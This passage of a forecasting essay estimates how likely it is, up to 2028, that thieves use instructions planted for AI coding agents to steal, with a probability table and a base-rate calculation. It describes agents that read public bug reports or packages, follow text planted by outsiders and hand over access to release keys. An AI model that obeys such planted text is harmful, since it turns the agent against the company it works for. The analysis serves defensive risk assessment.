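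A small company can pay the same price for AI as a large one and still be less protected, because it may have nobody who knows what to ask the AI to check. Its best hope is that suppliers build the protection in. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for auto mode's classifier, which gives a two-person company much the same check as a larger team. Cheap AI labor probably makes most small companies worth an automated attempt but not weeks of an attacker's attention. Small companies that hold cryptocurrency are the exception, since one success can pay for thousands of failures.

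### Forecasts to the end of 2028

If agents' resistance to planted instructions grows faster than their exposure to them, these instructions will remain mostly a subject for researchers. If the two keep pace, criminals will use planted instructions occasionally, usually alongside malicious code. If exposure grows faster, planted instructions will become a routine way to steal. The table's probabilities are the author's judgment, and each applies to the calendar year named. A theft counts as confirmed if the victim, a law-enforcement agency or two independent security companies publicly say that it began when an agent followed text planted by an outsider.

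| Case | Definition | 2027 | 2028 | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance wins | No confirmed theft above $1 million, and adaptive tests by outsiders succeed in under 0.1% of attempts on three leading coding agents with default settings | 20% | 30% | Several developers publish results from the same adaptive test |
| Standoff | Anything between the other two cases | 70% | 45% | Investigators find planted text mainly in attacks that also use malicious code |
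| Exposure wins | Ten or more confirmed thefts above $1 million | 10% | 25% | A repeat of Nakibly and Babo's GitHub count finds over 100 attacks a month |

A standoff is the most likely outcome for 2027 because criminals are slow to change tools and malicious packages still work. The number of attacks counted on GitHub never exceeded 15 a month between June and September 2026, and it would have to be several times higher before planted text looked like a mass business.

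By 2028, both of the other cases become more likely. Developers will have had time to fix the way their software presents strangers' text, and more agents may run in isolation by default. But more agents will also be able to spend money. And if defenses such as waiting periods and npm's block on installation scripts make malicious packages less profitable, criminals may turn to planted text, which wasn't worth learning to use in 2026.

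Willison had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026. The phrase refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after engineers had grown used to a known fault. By early December, no publicly confirmed theft of that size had begun with a planted instruction. The prediction may still be right about the mechanism even if it is wrong about the year, since people can take the same risk many times before it causes a disaster.

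The author estimates about a 20% chance that the first confirmed theft above $10 million that begins with a planted instruction will happen by the end of 2027, and a 45% chance by the end of 2028. A simple calculation gives roughly the same figures. Suppose thieves steal more than $10 million from technology or cryptocurrency companies 20 times a year, and 1% of those thefts in 2027 and 2% in 2028 are confirmed to have started with a planted instruction. The chance of at least one such theft is then 18% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028. If the shares were 2% and 4% instead, the chances would rise to 33% and 70%, so the forecast depends heavily on shares that nobody has measured.

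The most likely victim is a cryptocurrency company with a few dozen employees, where an agent that reads public bug reports or packages can also access a key used to release software. Such a company can lose $10 million at once, but it may not have enough staff to limit its agents' access. It may also keep no record of what its agents read, so the first theft of this kind could happen long before anyone confirms one.
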